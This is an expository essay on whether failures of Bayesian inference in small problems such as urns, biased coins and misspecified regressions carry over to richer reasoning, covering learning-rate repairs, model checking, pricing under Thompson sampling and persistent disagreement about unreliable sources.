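# Do the failures of simple models of rational inference carry over to richer reasoning?

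## What is a simple model of reasoning, and what counts as its failing?

Rational inference means forming and revising beliefs in line with the evidence. Much of what researchers know about it comes from very small problems, such as two urns of coloured chips, a coin of unknown bias, or a few agents who pass reports to one another. Philosophers use these problems to work out what a rational person ought to believe, statisticians to find out when a method of inference goes wrong, and psychologists and economists to compare what people believe with what they ought to believe. Researchers can calculate the right answer to problems this small, but usually nobody can do so for a doctor's diagnosis, a jury's verdict or a scientist's choice between theories. It is therefore unclear how much of what holds for small problems also holds for large ones.

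The standard account of rational inference is Bayesian. It represents degrees of belief, called credences, as numbers between 0 and 1, so a person who is 80% confident of rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* describes two core norms, one for a person's credences at a single time and one for how those credences change.

At a single time, credences should be coherent, meaning they follow the laws of probability. The encyclopedia's example of incoherence is a person with a credence of 0.75 in some claim and 0.30 in its negation. If this person buys bets at prices that match their credences, they will pay $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true, and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket wins, so they spend $105 to get back $100. Not everyone accepts this link between credences and bets, since a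 confident person may hate betting. Coherence is also a weak requirement, since someone with a credence of 0.99 that the moon is hollow and 0.01 that it is not is still coherent.

### Bayes' rule and the two urns

The norm for change is Bayes' rule. In the form that is easiest to use, the odds on a hypothesis after the evidence equal the odds before, multiplied by the likelihood ratio:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

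The prior is the probability a person gives a hypothesis before taking the evidence into account, and the posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is under one hypothesis than under another.

*Errors in Probabilistic Reasoning and Judgment Biases* (Benjamin, 2018) repeats an example that the psychologist Ward Edwards published in 1968. Urn A holds 70% red chips and 30% blue, and urn B holds the reverse. Someone picks an urn at random and draws twelve chips, putting each one back before drawing the next. Eight are red and four are blue. How confident should an observer be that the urn is A?

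The prior odds are 1 to 1. Each red chip is 7/3 times as probable under A as under B, so it multiplies the odds on A by 7/3, and each blue chip multiplies them by 3/7. The four blues cancel four of the reds, and the remaining four reds bring the odds to (7/3)^4, or about 30 to 1, which is a probability of about 0.97.

A longer calculation gives the same figure. The chance of exactly eight reds in twelve draws is 0.231 from urn A and 0.008 from urn B. Before the draw, the observer's credence is therefore half of 0.231 in "urn A and eight reds" and half of 0.008 in "urn B and eight reds". The draw rules out every other possibility. The encyclopedia describes updating as setting the excluded possibilities to zero and scaling up the rest by a common factor, so these two credences keep their ratio and grow until they sum to 1.

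The prior matters as much as the evidence. If the person choosing the urn picked A only one time in ten, the prior odds on A would be 1 to 9, the posterior odds a little over 3 to 1, and the credence in A about 0.77.

### What the example takes for granted

Only the surplus of reds over blues affects the result, so 1,004 reds and 1,000 blues would also give 30 to 1 in favour of urn A. Anyone who drew such a sample would suspect that the urn was neither A nor B, but the observer in the example cannot, because the problem guarantees that the list of hypotheses is complete. Suppose that there had also been a third urn, half red and half blue, and that all three were equally likely. Eight reds in twelve is a fairly ordinary result for that urn, and the credence in A drops from 0.97 to 0.64. An observer who never thought of the third urn cannot make this correction, because Bayes' rule only divides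 credence among the hypotheses it starts with.

The problem also supplies the likelihoods. If the urns were really 60–40 and 40–60, the same twelve chips would justify a credence of only 0.84. The problem also treats the draws as independent. If the chips were stuck together in pairs, twelve chips would amount to six draws, and the credence would again be about 0.84. Finally, the problem assumes honest reporting. If an observer heard about the chips from somebody who would have announced eight reds whatever came out of the urn, the announcement would have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the observer should stay at 0.5.

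Lastly, a simple model assumes that calculation takes no time or effort. This is nearly true with two hypotheses, but the answers to thirty yes-or-no questions can combine in more than a billion ways, and *Computable Bayesian Epistemology* points out that a person could in principle assign probabilities to infinitely many propositions. No reasoner with limited capacity can revise all those probabilities exactly every time it learns something new.

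Most of the hard questions about rational inference come from removing one of these five guarantees. What does the rule do when the truth is not on the list? Will two people ever agree if they disagree about the likelihoods, or about whether a source is honest? What should a reasoner do if they cannot finish the calculation? In everyday judgement, all five guarantees may be missing at once.

### Why researchers use problems this small

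The artificiality of these problems gives researchers a known right answer against which to measure errors. According to Benjamin, the economist David Grether chose chips and urns for experiments published in 1980 because participants could see the random process for themselves and had fewer unstated details to fill in. A story about a realistic person or company leaves much more room for people to use background knowledge that the experimenter never thought of.

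Small problems can also separate one error from another. Grether's description of updating raises each part of Bayes' rule to a power:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^c × (prior odds)^d

A reasoner who follows the rule has c = 1 and d = 1. A value of c below 1 means the reasoner treats the evidence as weaker than it is, and a value of d below 1 means the same for the prior. When the urns are equally likely, the prior odds are 1, and 1 raised to any power is 1, so d has no effect and any error must come from the use of the evidence. People usually answer Edwards's question with 70% to 80%. An answer of 70%, which is the confidence a single red chip would justify, corresponds to c = 1/4.

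Researchers who study neural networks use the same device. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) explains that nobody knows the true posterior for a task in ordinary language, so we cannot tell from good performance there whether a network is doing real Bayesian computation or using a rule of thumb or a memorised template. Dalal, Misra and Parekh (2026), in *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection*, therefore trained a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, on a problem with an exact solution. A hidden function pairs each of sixteen symbols with one of the same sixteen. Half the time the function is a rotation, which adds the same number to every symbol and wraps round at the end. Otherwise it is a one-to-one pairing chosen at random. The network receives the pairs one at a time. The correct credence that the function is a rotation is 0.5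 after one pair, 0.938 after a second pair that fits the same rotation, and 0.995 after a third.

With ordinary integers as symbols, the network's uncertainty about the next pair differed from the correct amount by an average of 0.12 bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in a fair coin toss. When the experimenters relabelled the symbols afresh for every sequence, the gap rose to 1.28 bits. Relabelling does not change the correct answer under Bayes' rule, so the error had to come from the network. When they instead scrambled the labels once and kept them fixed, the gap almost disappeared, which showed that the network had trouble with changing labels rather than unfamiliar ones. Tracing an error this closely probably requires a task whose right answer is not a matter of opinion.

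### Idealisations and artefacts

An idealisation is a deliberate simplification or falsehood in a model. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Models in Science*, its purpose is to make something complicated easier to handle or understand. Some idealisations leave things out, as when a model of the planets ignores everything about them except their motion. Others distort, as when a physicist treats an ice rink as frictionless. The urn problem does both, since it omits the observer's mood and the consequences of a mistake, and assumes the observer has unlimited computing power. *Understanding (With) Toy Models* (Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann, 2016) defines toy models as highly idealised and extremely simple, and the two urns fit that definition well.

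An artefact is a result that comes from a model's simplifications and not from the thing modelled. Roussos (2021), in *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, argues that Bayesian accounts of rational belief are themselves models, and that users need something like a map key to know what to read as a claim about real reasoners and what to ignore. The leading example is logical omniscience. A coherent agent in the standard Bayesian model gives credence 1 to every logical truth. Read literally, this implies that mathematicians were irrational when they were unsure about Fermat's Last Theorem. Roussos thinks that is plainly wrong, and suggests that modellers can treat omniscience as an artefact of how the model represents propositions.

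Not everyone would classify it that way. *Why Ideal Epistemology?* distinguishes idealisation as simplification from the "ideal" as perfect rationality, and argues that norms of perfect rationality apply to human beings even though they fail to satisfy them. The disagreement is over whether "ought" implies "can" when human limits are held fixed. On this view, a student with a credence of 0.6 in a theorem they cannot prove has fallen short of a genuine norm. For Roussos, the case may show only where the model stops being useful. The dispute matters little for the urns, because anyone with a pencil can do the sum, but it matters a good deal for problems too big to calculate.

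### Three kinds of failure

People who say that Bayesian reasoning "fails" in some small problem can mean very different things by it.

Failure may mean that the rule itself fails, so that a reasoner who follows it exactly ends up with bad beliefs. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (2014) gives a simple example in which a coin is fair, but the reasoner considers only the hypotheses that it lands heads 20% of the time or 80% of the time. After 55 heads in 100 tosses, the rule gives odds of about a million to one in favour of 80%, although both hypotheses are equally far from the truth.

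Or they may mean that a reasoner fails to follow the rule, as when somebody answers 75% to the urn question.

A supposed failure can also be an artefact of the model's assumptions. Roussos gives an example from voting theory. Simulations suggested that majority voting becomes more likely to run in a circle, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X, as the number of voters grows. The simulations assumed that every ranking of the options was equally common. Under certain systematic departures from that assumption, even very slight ones, the chance of a circle instead approaches zero as the number of voters grows.

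It matters which of these someone has found, because each needs a different repair. A calculator would correct the person who answers 75%, but the person with the fair coin would only use it to compute an unwarranted certainty more precisely. An artefact requires a change in the model or in how people read it, not in the reasoner.

People can disagree about whether a case counts as a failure of a model. A defender of Bayes' rule can argue that the coin case is not a failure of the rule, because the rule is only meant to divide credence sensibly among the hypotheses supplied, and the fault lies with whoever left out the fair coin. This seems right, but people outside the laboratory rarely have a list of hypotheses that contains the exact truth, so they still need to know how the rule behaves without one. Whether a case counts as a failure also depends on what the model is for. Roussos notes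 that a counterexample counts directly against a model only when it lies within the model's intended domain. For example, a model of uncertainty about chips is no worse for being unable to handle uncertainty about theorems. A case outside the domain is a reason to build another model, or to prefer a rival that does the same job and covers more cases.

### What "carries over" can mean

Suppose someone has found a genuine failure of reasoning in urn problems. The claim that it carries over to medicine or investment could mean that in those fields the same error appears, the same cause operates, or the same remedy works. Evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

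Whether an error recurs is harder to check than it looks, because an observer needs to know the correct answer in the richer case, and that answer tends to be unavailable. An investor who barely changes their mind after a company announces good results resembles the person who sees eight red chips and says 70%. But honest reporting is no longer guaranteed, and the investor may have doubts about the company's accounts, in which case a small revision could be exactly right.

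Benjamin uses "bias" for every departure from correct reasoning, but warns that the psychological origins differ. The gambler's fallacy, the belief that tails is likely to follow heads, comes from a mistaken picture of how independent random processes work. The belief that the average of a large sample varies as much as the average of a small one comes from a failure to understand or apply a deep statistical principle. These differences can affect who makes an error, in what circumstances, and whether any intervention would reduce it.

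A single cause can produce errors in opposite directions. In Edwards's problem, a person who underweights evidence and priors alike, with c and d both at one half, has a credence in urn A of 0.84, which is lower than the correct 0.97. If the prior odds on A are instead 1 to 99 and the twelve chips are the same, this person's credence is 0.35, which is higher than the correct 0.23. An observer who looked only for credences that are too low would wrongly conclude that the person no longer makes an error.

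Behaviour alone is seldom enough to identify its cause. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (2026) compares two ways of fine-tuning a language model to recommend flights. Training on the outputs of an optimal Bayesian model produced nearly Bayesian behaviour, while training on the true answers produced behaviour that was less Bayesian. To find out why, the researchers looked for the quantities of Bayes' rule inside the models, then swapped the encoded beliefs between them, which transferred part of the advantage. Better beliefs therefore explain some of the difference in behaviour, and something else, perhaps how each model turns a belief into a choice, must explain the rest.

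Benjamin lists three kinds of remedy: presenting the problem differently, training people to think about it correctly, and doing the calculation for them from inputs they provide. The third fully solves urn problems, because the question gives the inputs. A doctor with the same calculator must still estimate how probable the symptoms are under each disease, and any errors in those estimates will carry through to the answer. So the cause of a failure might carry over to richer reasoning even if the remedy does not. A remedy can also work on failures with different causes. For example, more time to think may help one person correct a careless sum and another remember a forgotten hypothesis.

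The statistician Leonard Savage called a problem a small world when its possible states, acts and outcomes can all be listed in advance. Binmore (2017) stresses in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage thought it ridiculous to apply his own Bayesian theory anywhere else. In a large world, any list a reasoner could draw up beforehand leaves out some relevant possibilities, as when a doctor meets a disease that nobody has yet described.

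## What does Bayes' rule do when none of the hypotheses is true?

Statisticians call a set of hypotheses misspecified when none of them is true. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, by Peter Grünwald and Thijs van Ommen, gives about the smallest possible example, in which a coin is fair but the reasoner allows only a 20% or an 80% chance of heads. Starting from even odds, each head multiplies the odds on 80% by 4 and each tail divides them by 4, so the odds depend only on how many more heads than tails there are. If 100 tosses give 54 heads, there are 8 more heads than tails, and the odds are 4^8, or 65,536 to 1, in favour of 80%.

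The reasoner often becomes this confident by chance. In about 48% of runs of 100 tosses, a fair coin gives a surplus of at least 8 heads or tails, and so odds of at least 65,536 to 1. With more tosses, the proportion of heads gets closer to one half, but the surplus is a random walk, and its typical size grows with the square root of the number of tosses. It is around 10 after 100 tosses and around 100 after 10,000. A surplus of 100 gives odds of 4^100 to 1, a number with 61 digits. By 10,000 tosses, the chance of odds at least as lopsided as 65,536 to 1 has risen to 94%.

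The reasoner does not stay with one answer. The surplus returns to zero from time to time, which makes the odds even again, and they may then swing toward the other hypothesis. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2011) cites a 1966 result by the statistician Robert Berk that a posterior can alternate forever between hypotheses that are equally near the truth. Someone who watched the coin for long enough would be practically certain of each hypothesis at different times, even if they made no arithmetic mistakes.

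Now suppose the reasoner allows every chance of heads from 20% to 80%, with equal credence throughout the range. After the same 54 heads, about 95% of the posterior lies between 44% and 63%. Further tosses draw it towards 50%, because the hypotheses now include a fair coin.

Filling the gaps in the list of hypotheses is not enough in general. According to Grünwald and van Ommen, a posterior settles as fast as it would with a true hypothesis on the list only if the set of hypotheses is convex, meaning it contains every blend of its members. For a single toss, an even blend of the 20% coin and the 80% coin is a fair coin, which the full range contains. The standard models for fitting a line to data are not convex. To make them convex, a statistician would have to let the scatter around the line follow a blend of any number of bell curves, which is not practical.

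### The nearest hypothesis

The fair coin is a special case because the two hypotheses are equally bad. Usually one of them is better, and then Bayes' rule tends to find it. "Better" here has a precise meaning, which comes from a quantity called the Kullback–Leibler divergence. To calculate it, take each possible observation, find how many times more probable it is under the truth than under the hypothesis, and take the logarithm. Then average these logarithms, weighting each by the true probability of the observation:

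divergence = sum over all x of p(x) × log [p(x) / h(x)]

Here p(x) is the true probability of observation x, and h(x) is its probability under the hypothesis. The divergence is zero when the two match exactly and positive otherwise.

With logarithms to base 2, the fair coin has a divergence of 0.32 bits per toss from both hypotheses. If the coin really lands heads 60% of the time, the divergence is 0.15 bits for the 80% hypothesis and 0.55 bits for the 20% hypothesis. Because of this 0.40-bit difference, a typical toss multiplies the odds on 80% by 2^0.4, or about 1.3, and 100 tosses typically bring them to about a trillion to one. The odds grow more slowly than they would if 80% were true, and after 50 tosses there is still roughly a one-in-ten chance that the evidence does not favour the better hypothesis.

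Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a very general version of this result. If the observations are independent draws from one fixed source, the posterior concentrates around the hypothesis with the smallest divergence from the truth, provided that the prior puts enough weight close to that hypothesis and the set of hypotheses is not too complex. The measure of complexity differs from the usual one for sets that contain the truth. The condition on the prior is not enough by itself. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2015), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, constructed examples in which the prior gives weight to hypotheses with nearly the smallest divergence, but the posterior still fails to concentrate where it should.

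Whether the nearest hypothesis is useful depends on what the reasoner needs it for. With the 60% coin, someone who thinks the chance of heads is 80% will still be right to guess heads on every toss. But they will also pay up to 80 cents for a ticket worth 60 cents, if it returns a dollar on heads.

The results for larger models are similarly mixed. Kleijn and van der Vaart show that a statistician who fits a curve to data, assuming that the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve), will still find the right curve in the long run, under suitable conditions, even if the errors follow some other distribution. Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan (2015) give a much less reassuring example in *On the Brittleness of Bayesian Inference*. Someone who fits a bell curve to data of another shape will eventually learn the correct mean and standard deviation, but may be badly wrong about extreme events.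 The true probability of an event six standard deviations from the mean can be about 14 million times what the bell curve implies. They admit that the distribution behind this figure is so odd that anyone would notice it in a moderate amount of data. A distribution with an ordinary middle and somewhat fatter tails would be much harder to notice, and those tails matter to anyone insuring against floods or market crashes.

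The logarithm in the formula also makes the divergence sensitive to rare observations. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) explains that the penalty for an observation grows without limit as its probability under the hypothesis approaches zero. A single outlier can therefore move the estimate a long way, even if the analyst has no interest in outliers.

### A regression with too many easy points

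The problems seen with the coin, which has two hypotheses and one unknown number, can also arise in more realistic models. Grünwald and van Ommen built their main example from linear regression, a standard statistical tool that predicts one quantity, Y, from a weighted sum of others. The reasoner has 50 candidate predictors, does not know how many are relevant, and considers 51 models, from one that uses no predictors to one that uses all 50. The prior favours the simpler models. Every model assumes that the noise, the scatter of Y around its predicted value, is equally large everywhere.

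In the experiment, that assumption is false. Before generating each data point, the computer tosses a fair coin. On heads, it produces an "easy" point, at which Y and all the predictors are exactly zero. On tails, it draws the predictors at random and sets Y to a tenth of the sum of the first four, plus noise. About half the points have no noise. The reasoner's other assumptions are correct, and the model with four predictors includes the true weights. The easy points lie exactly on the line the reasoner is looking for.

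The easy points do a great deal of harm to standard Bayesian inference, which performed excellently when the noise really was constant. With the easy points, its squared error, averaged over 30 runs, was about three times the lowest achievable until the sample reached about 100 points. The posterior moved to models with far too many predictors. It was also overconfident, predicting smaller errors than actually occurred.

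The error did fall in larger samples, but recovery took far more data with 100 candidate predictors than with 50. The extra predictors were irrelevant, and they had made no difference when the noise was constant. This suggests that a reasoner with an unlimited supply of predictors would never recover, though the experiments cannot prove it.

This happens because hypotheses gain credence by giving high probability to the data, and they can gain a lot at the easy points, where Y is always exactly zero. In a version of the experiment that used polynomial curves, the combined prediction of all the models, weighted by their posterior probabilities, was very narrow at zero and wider elsewhere after 50 points. No single hypothesis on the list can have that shape, because each has the same noise level everywhere. The combined prediction was centred in the wrong place away from zero, but it lost less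 there than it gained at the easy points.

The combination gave the data a higher probability than the best single hypothesis did, but it did badly when judged by its distance from Y. Standard Bayesian inference works well for compressing a file, even with a false model, because only the probabilities matter for that task. The failure appears when somebody uses the same posterior for a different task that the best hypothesis on the list would have done well.

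Grünwald and Langford, in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification*, had already proved that a reasoner may never recover. Their reasoner has an infinite list of rules for guessing a yes-or-no label. One rule is wrong 20% of the time. All the others are wrong up to 36% of the time, but they make their mistakes only on certain hard examples. Because there are infinitely many worse rules, in any finite sample some will by luck have made no mistakes. The reasoner wrongly assumes that a rule is equally likely to err on every example, and so ends up with far more credence in a lucky rule than in the good one. The lucky rule makes mistakes on new examples, but by then another has a perfect record. The error rate can stay near 36% however much data arrives.

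The proof depends on a particular way of turning rules into probabilities and on a prior that declines slowly along the list. Another learning method analysed in the same paper does converge on the best rule.

Grünwald and van Ommen are cautious about how far their example applies to real data. They call it "evilly chosen", expect that a practitioner would easily spot the problem, and say that its main strength is to show what can happen in principle. The effect persisted under changes to the distribution of the predictors and most changes to the prior. It shrank but did not vanish when the easy points were only close to zero. Several non-Bayesian methods for choosing a model also had severe problems with these data, so the weakness is not unique to Bayes' rule.

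They knew of only one relevant experiment on real datasets, a 2013 master's thesis in which standard Bayesian inference did somewhat better on most datasets than a modified method designed to handle misspecification. The thesis used a hybrid that also did poorly on the artificial data, so it is weak evidence either way. Evolutionary trees provide a more suggestive link to practice. Bayesian methods for reconstructing them tend to give overconfident results, and Ziheng Yang conjectured in 2007 that the cause is a more complicated problem related to the fair coin problem.

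### Giving the evidence less weight

Statisticians have proposed many repairs. The simplest raises the likelihood to a power w, which they call the learning rate:

posterior odds = (likelihood ratio)^w × prior odds

With w = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with w = 0 the evidence has no effect. Grether used the same formula to describe people's mistakes, except that here w replaces c and the prior is left unchanged. In an urn experiment, a value below 1 is an error because the experimenter guarantees that one of the hypotheses is true. Without that guarantee, giving the evidence less weight might be sensible, so it is hard to tell whether someone who reacts weakly to evidence in everyday life is making a mistake.

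A lower learning rate sometimes corrects the reasoner's mistake. If the chips in the urn are stuck together in pairs and the reasoner treats each chip as a separate draw, he counts every piece of evidence twice. Setting w to one half cancels the double counting and gives the correct credence of 0.84.

The repair works much less well on the 0.2/0.8 coin. With w = 0.4, the 54 heads give odds of 65,536^0.4, or about 84 to 1. The reasoner is less overconfident than before, but still has a credence of nearly 0.99 in a false hypothesis that is no better than its rival. The improvement also doesn't last, because after 10,000 tosses a typical surplus of 100 gives odds of 4^40, or about 10^24 to 1. To keep the odds moderate, w would have to shrink roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of tosses. But a reasoner who shrank w that way would learn very slowly when one of the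 hypotheses was true.

The right value of w therefore depends on how the hypotheses are wrong, which the reasoner does not know. Choosing the value under which the predictions gave the data the highest probability does not help in the regression. It gives a w close to 1, because the combined prediction already scores so well on that measure. Grünwald and van Ommen use a method called SafeBayes, which changes the score slightly. It tries a range of values of w from 1 down to 1/256. For each value, it goes through the data in order and, before each point, forms the posterior from the earlier points. It then calculates how well a single hypothesis drawn at random from that posterior would, on average, predict the next point. SafeBayes chooses the value of w with the best total score. Because the hypotheses are scored one at a time, a value of w cannot score well just because they predict well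 when combined.

In the regression with easy points, SafeBayes usually chose a w near 0.4. It needed about twice as much data as the version with constant noise to reach a given level of error, which is as good as one could expect when half the points carry almost no information. When the model was correct, it did slightly worse than standard Bayesian inference in the main experiments. Awkwardly, the chosen w depends on the order of the data, even when the order is meaningless.

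Jewson reviews the wider range of repairs as of March 2026, many of which address the width of the posterior. With a correct model and plenty of data, an interval that contains 95% of the posterior will also contain the true value in about 95% of repeated samples. With a false model, the posterior settles around the nearest hypothesis but usually has the wrong width, so its 95% intervals do not contain even that hypothesis in about 95% of samples. Some methods choose w to restore the correct rate. A single number cannot in general do this for every unknown quantity in a model, because the posterior may be too narrow for one and too wide for another. Other methods adjust the shape of the posterior directly.

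A more radical group of methods replaces the likelihood with some other measure of how badly a hypothesis fits, for example one that limits the influence of outliers. The reasoner then learns about the hypothesis that is nearest by that measure, and can choose a measure that suits the task. However, the new measure has no natural scale. Doubling it leaves the best-fitting hypothesis unchanged but makes the posterior more confident, so the statistician has to bring back a learning rate to set the scale. Jewson calls the field new and fast moving. Under all of these methods the hypotheses are still false, and more data generally does not fix that, although it does reduce the influence of a poor prior.

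### Models that are almost right

Small errors in a model can do little damage, as in the example Owhadi and colleagues begin with. A bag contains 101 fair coins and one that always lands heads. Someone picks a coin at random, tosses it ten times and gets ten heads. The probability that the coin is the one that always lands heads is about 0.91. This probability barely changes if the person believes that the bag holds 100 coins instead of 102, or if the "fair" coins land tails 51% of the time.

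They then show that Bayesian inference can be extremely fragile, or "brittle", when the reasoner records continuous measurements very precisely. Two people whose models differ arbitrarily little can see the same data and reach opposite conclusions. This holds for nearly any model and any quantity that somebody wants to estimate. If the measurements are precise enough, some models within a tiny distance of the original give a posterior estimate close to the highest value that any hypothesis in the model allows, and others give one close to the lowest.

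For example, a reasoner wants to estimate the average of a quantity that lies between 0 and 1, using a family of hypotheses, some of which put the average near 0 and others near 1. A single measurement of 0.5 gives a posterior estimate of 0.5. We then alter every hypothesis except those that put the average very close to 1, making a measurement in a very narrow range around 0.5 a billion times less probable. Because the range is so narrow, this hardly changes any hypothesis as a whole. But the actual measurement fell in that range, so it now strongly favors the unaltered hypotheses, and the estimate moves to nearly 1. A similar alteration moves it to nearly 0.

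One objection is that nobody could place the gap without first seeing the data. Owhadi and colleagues reply that any worst-case analysis chooses the worst model after seeing the data, so the objection would rule out all such analyses. That is a fair defence of the mathematics, but it does not show that the danger is common. Someone who writes down a model in advance might leave such a narrow gap by accident, but a measurement would rarely land in it.

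A second objection is that the altered models are unrealistic because most of their hypotheses make the actual data almost impossible. The same researchers responded by requiring every hypothesis to give the data a probability within some factor of a common reference value. In their example, the highest possible estimate before seeing the data is 0.5. If the factor is 1, all the hypotheses give the data the same probability, so the data cannot change the estimate. A factor of 2 lets the highest possible estimate rise to 0.8, and a factor of 10 lets it rise to 0.99. Learning requires hypotheses that give the data different probabilities, and those differences also let a small change to the model have large effects. The researchers accept that worst-case bounds are not the only measure of robustness.

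The same sensitivity can also help the reasoner. Suppose the person with the 0.2/0.8 coin had initially given a probability of one thousandth to the true hypothesis, that the coin was fair. After 54 heads in 100 tosses, they would favour the fair coin by about 38,000 to 1, instead of being nearly certain of a false hypothesis.

### Checking the model against the data

However, the reasoner can reserve that thousandth for the fair coin only if they have thought of it. Reserving some credence for "none of the above" does not solve the problem, because the reasoner can't update it without knowing how probable the data are if none of the listed hypotheses is true, and there is usually no way to calculate that. Gelman and Shalizi add that even with such a number, the effect on the other credences would generally be large.

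They distinguish the scientist from the "Bayesian agent", an imaginary reasoner, or now often a piece of software, that learns only by Bayes' rule. The agent is certain that one of its hypotheses is exactly true, but the scientist who uses it is not, and in social science can be fairly sure that all of them are false. The scientist should therefore check the agent's work with a method that does not assume that one of the hypotheses is true.

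After fitting the model, the statistician uses it to generate many artificial datasets of the same size as the real one, and looks for ways in which the real data stand out. A reasoner who is nearly certain that the coin lands heads 80% of the time should expect about 80 heads in another 100 tosses, and the chance of 54 or fewer is about 4 in a billion. The check therefore shows that 80% fits the data very badly, without anyone having to propose an alternative. Applying Bayes' rule would not reveal this, because it shows only that 80% is far better than 20%.

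Gelman and Shalizi describe how this worked on survey data about income and voting in American presidential elections. Their first model let each state lean towards one party or the other, but assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. Plots of the data against the fitted curves showed this assumption was wrong. When they let the effect of income vary, they found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich states such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election they wanted to include ethnic groups, and the improved model also failed, so they extended it again. They never calculated the probability that any of the models was true.

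This is evidence that misspecification matters outside artificial examples, since anyone relying on the first model would have missed a substantial fact about American politics. But unlike the coin example, it does not show a posterior growing certain of something false as data accumulate. It is also not a controlled comparison, because nobody knows the right answer and the account comes from the people who built the models.

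Some Bayesians reject such checks in principle, because they hold that a hypothesis can only be better or worse than its rivals, so testing one model on its own has no place in the theory. Gelman and Shalizi answer that this would be reasonable if the prior covered everything that might be true, but in practice it never does. They seem to be right, and if so, some rational inference has to happen outside Bayes' rule.

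A reasoner whose model fails a check may still not know what to do next. Every model of a complicated subject will fail some check if there are enough data, and a better model may be unavailable or impractical. Grünwald and van Ommen point out that people often use models they know to be false, for example in spam filters, because some version of the model predicts well enough. These people want the best version of a false model, and a lower learning rate may help them find it when another failed check would not.

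### When the reasoner's choices produce the data

In all these examples, the reasoner's beliefs don't affect the data it receives. But when a shop uses its beliefs about demand to set a price, they do affect its data, because it learns only how many people buy at that price. The economist Yaw Nyarko showed in 1991 that a monopolist with a false model of demand can cycle for ever. Dai, Chen and Qian (2026), in *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification*, work out when this happens for a reasoner who uses Thompson sampling, a popular method for learning by trial and error. The reasoner repeatedly picks a hypothesis at random, with probability equal to its credence in that hypothesis, and acts as if it were true.

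Suppose a firm can charge a high price or a low one and has two models of its customers. Model A predicts a weekly profit of 10 at the high price and 4 at the low price, and model B predicts the reverse. Actual profits vary around an average that neither model predicts correctly.

If the true averages are 8 at the high price and 9 at the low price, profits are closer to A's prediction when the firm follows A and charges the high price, and closer to B's when it follows B and charges the low price. The firm eventually becomes certain of one model and stops trying the other price. Luck in the early weeks helps determine which model that is. If it is A, the firm will charge the high price from then on and never learn that the low price is more profitable.

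If the true averages are 5 at the high price and 6 at the low price, each model predicts poorly at the price the firm charges when it favours that model. A week at the high price brings in about 5, which is much closer to B's prediction of 4 than to A's prediction of 10, so the firm moves towards B. It then tries the low price, earns about 6 where B predicted 10, and moves back towards A. The firm's credences never settle, however much data it collects, and it keeps charging the worse price part of the time.

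The firm reliably ends up with one model only if that model is closer to the truth at both prices, as A would be with averages of 8 and 5. In the other two cases, which model is nearest to the truth depends on the price the firm charges. The result about divergence assumes a fixed source of data, so it can't be used to predict where the firm's beliefs will end up.

The firm keeps switching because its own reactions to its beliefs push those beliefs back, whereas with the fair coin chance alone moves the odds. Dai and colleagues also consider more than two models. If the models' errors are roughly symmetrical, the conditions for the firm to keep returning to every model become harder to satisfy as the number of models grows. A firm with many false models is therefore more likely to settle on one, or move among a few, than to switch among all of them for ever.

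## Why can reasoners who follow Bayes' rule stay divided or stay wrong?

A reasoner who follows Bayes' rule can have the truth among their hypotheses and still never learn it. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) attributes to Savage the view that a Bayesian who gives the truth some credence will eventually learn it, as long as the evidence is informative. If that is right, two such people who see the same informative evidence should end up agreeing, however different their priors. But evidence can be uninformative for ordinary reasons. Two hypotheses may predict exactly the same observations, or the reasoner may stop making the observations that would tell them apart.

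### A source that may be lying

Suppose Ada and Ben each have a credence of 0.5 in a hypothesis H, and they hear about it from the same source. Each report is right 90% of the time if the source is honest and 10% of the time if it is lying. Ada's credence that the source is honest is 0.9 and Ben's is 0.1.

The source reports that H is true. If H is true, Ada expects this report with probability 0.82, which is 0.9 × 0.9 for an honest source that is right about H plus 0.1 × 0.1 for a liar that is mistaken about it. If H is false, she expects the report with probability 0.18. Her credence in H therefore rises from 0.5 to 0.82. Ben reverses the weights Ada gives to the source being honest and being a liar, so his credence falls from 0.5 to 0.18.

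A second report in favour of H moves Ada to 0.89 and Ben to 0.11, but further reports have almost no effect. However many they hear, Ada never gets above 0.9 and Ben never gets below 0.1. The table shows why.

| Possibility | Chance that a report favours H | Ada, before and after many reports | Ben, before and after many reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| H is true and the source is honest | 90% | 0.45 → 0.90 | 0.05 → 0.10 |
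| H is false and the source is lying | 90% | 0.05 → 0.10 | 0.45 → 0.90 |
| H is true and the source is lying | 10% | 0.05 → 0 | 0.45 → 0 |
| H is false and the source is honest | 10% | 0.45 → 0 | 0.05 → 0 |

A long run of reports that mostly favour H rules out the last two possibilities. The other two predict these reports equally well, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at 9 to 1 for Ada and 1 to 9 for Ben.

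By this point Ada and Ben both expect the next report to favour H with probability 0.9. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that people who agree about which events have zero probability will come to make the same predictions about future observations. Ada and Ben's predictions agree, as the theorem says they should, but they still disagree about H.

Ada and Ben need another kind of evidence. Suppose the source also makes claims about the weather, which they can check. An honest source is nine times as likely as a lying one to be right about the weather. After three correct claims, both have a credence in H above 0.98. This only works if a source that lies about H would also lie about the weather, which a careful liar would not do.

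### When the same evidence moves people apart

Psychologists call it belief polarisation when two people who disagree see the same evidence and each becomes more confident. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when Bayes' rule permits this, which many had treated as plainly irrational. They assume that the two people agree on which variables influence which and on every conditional probability, and differ only in their priors for variables that have no cause within the model.

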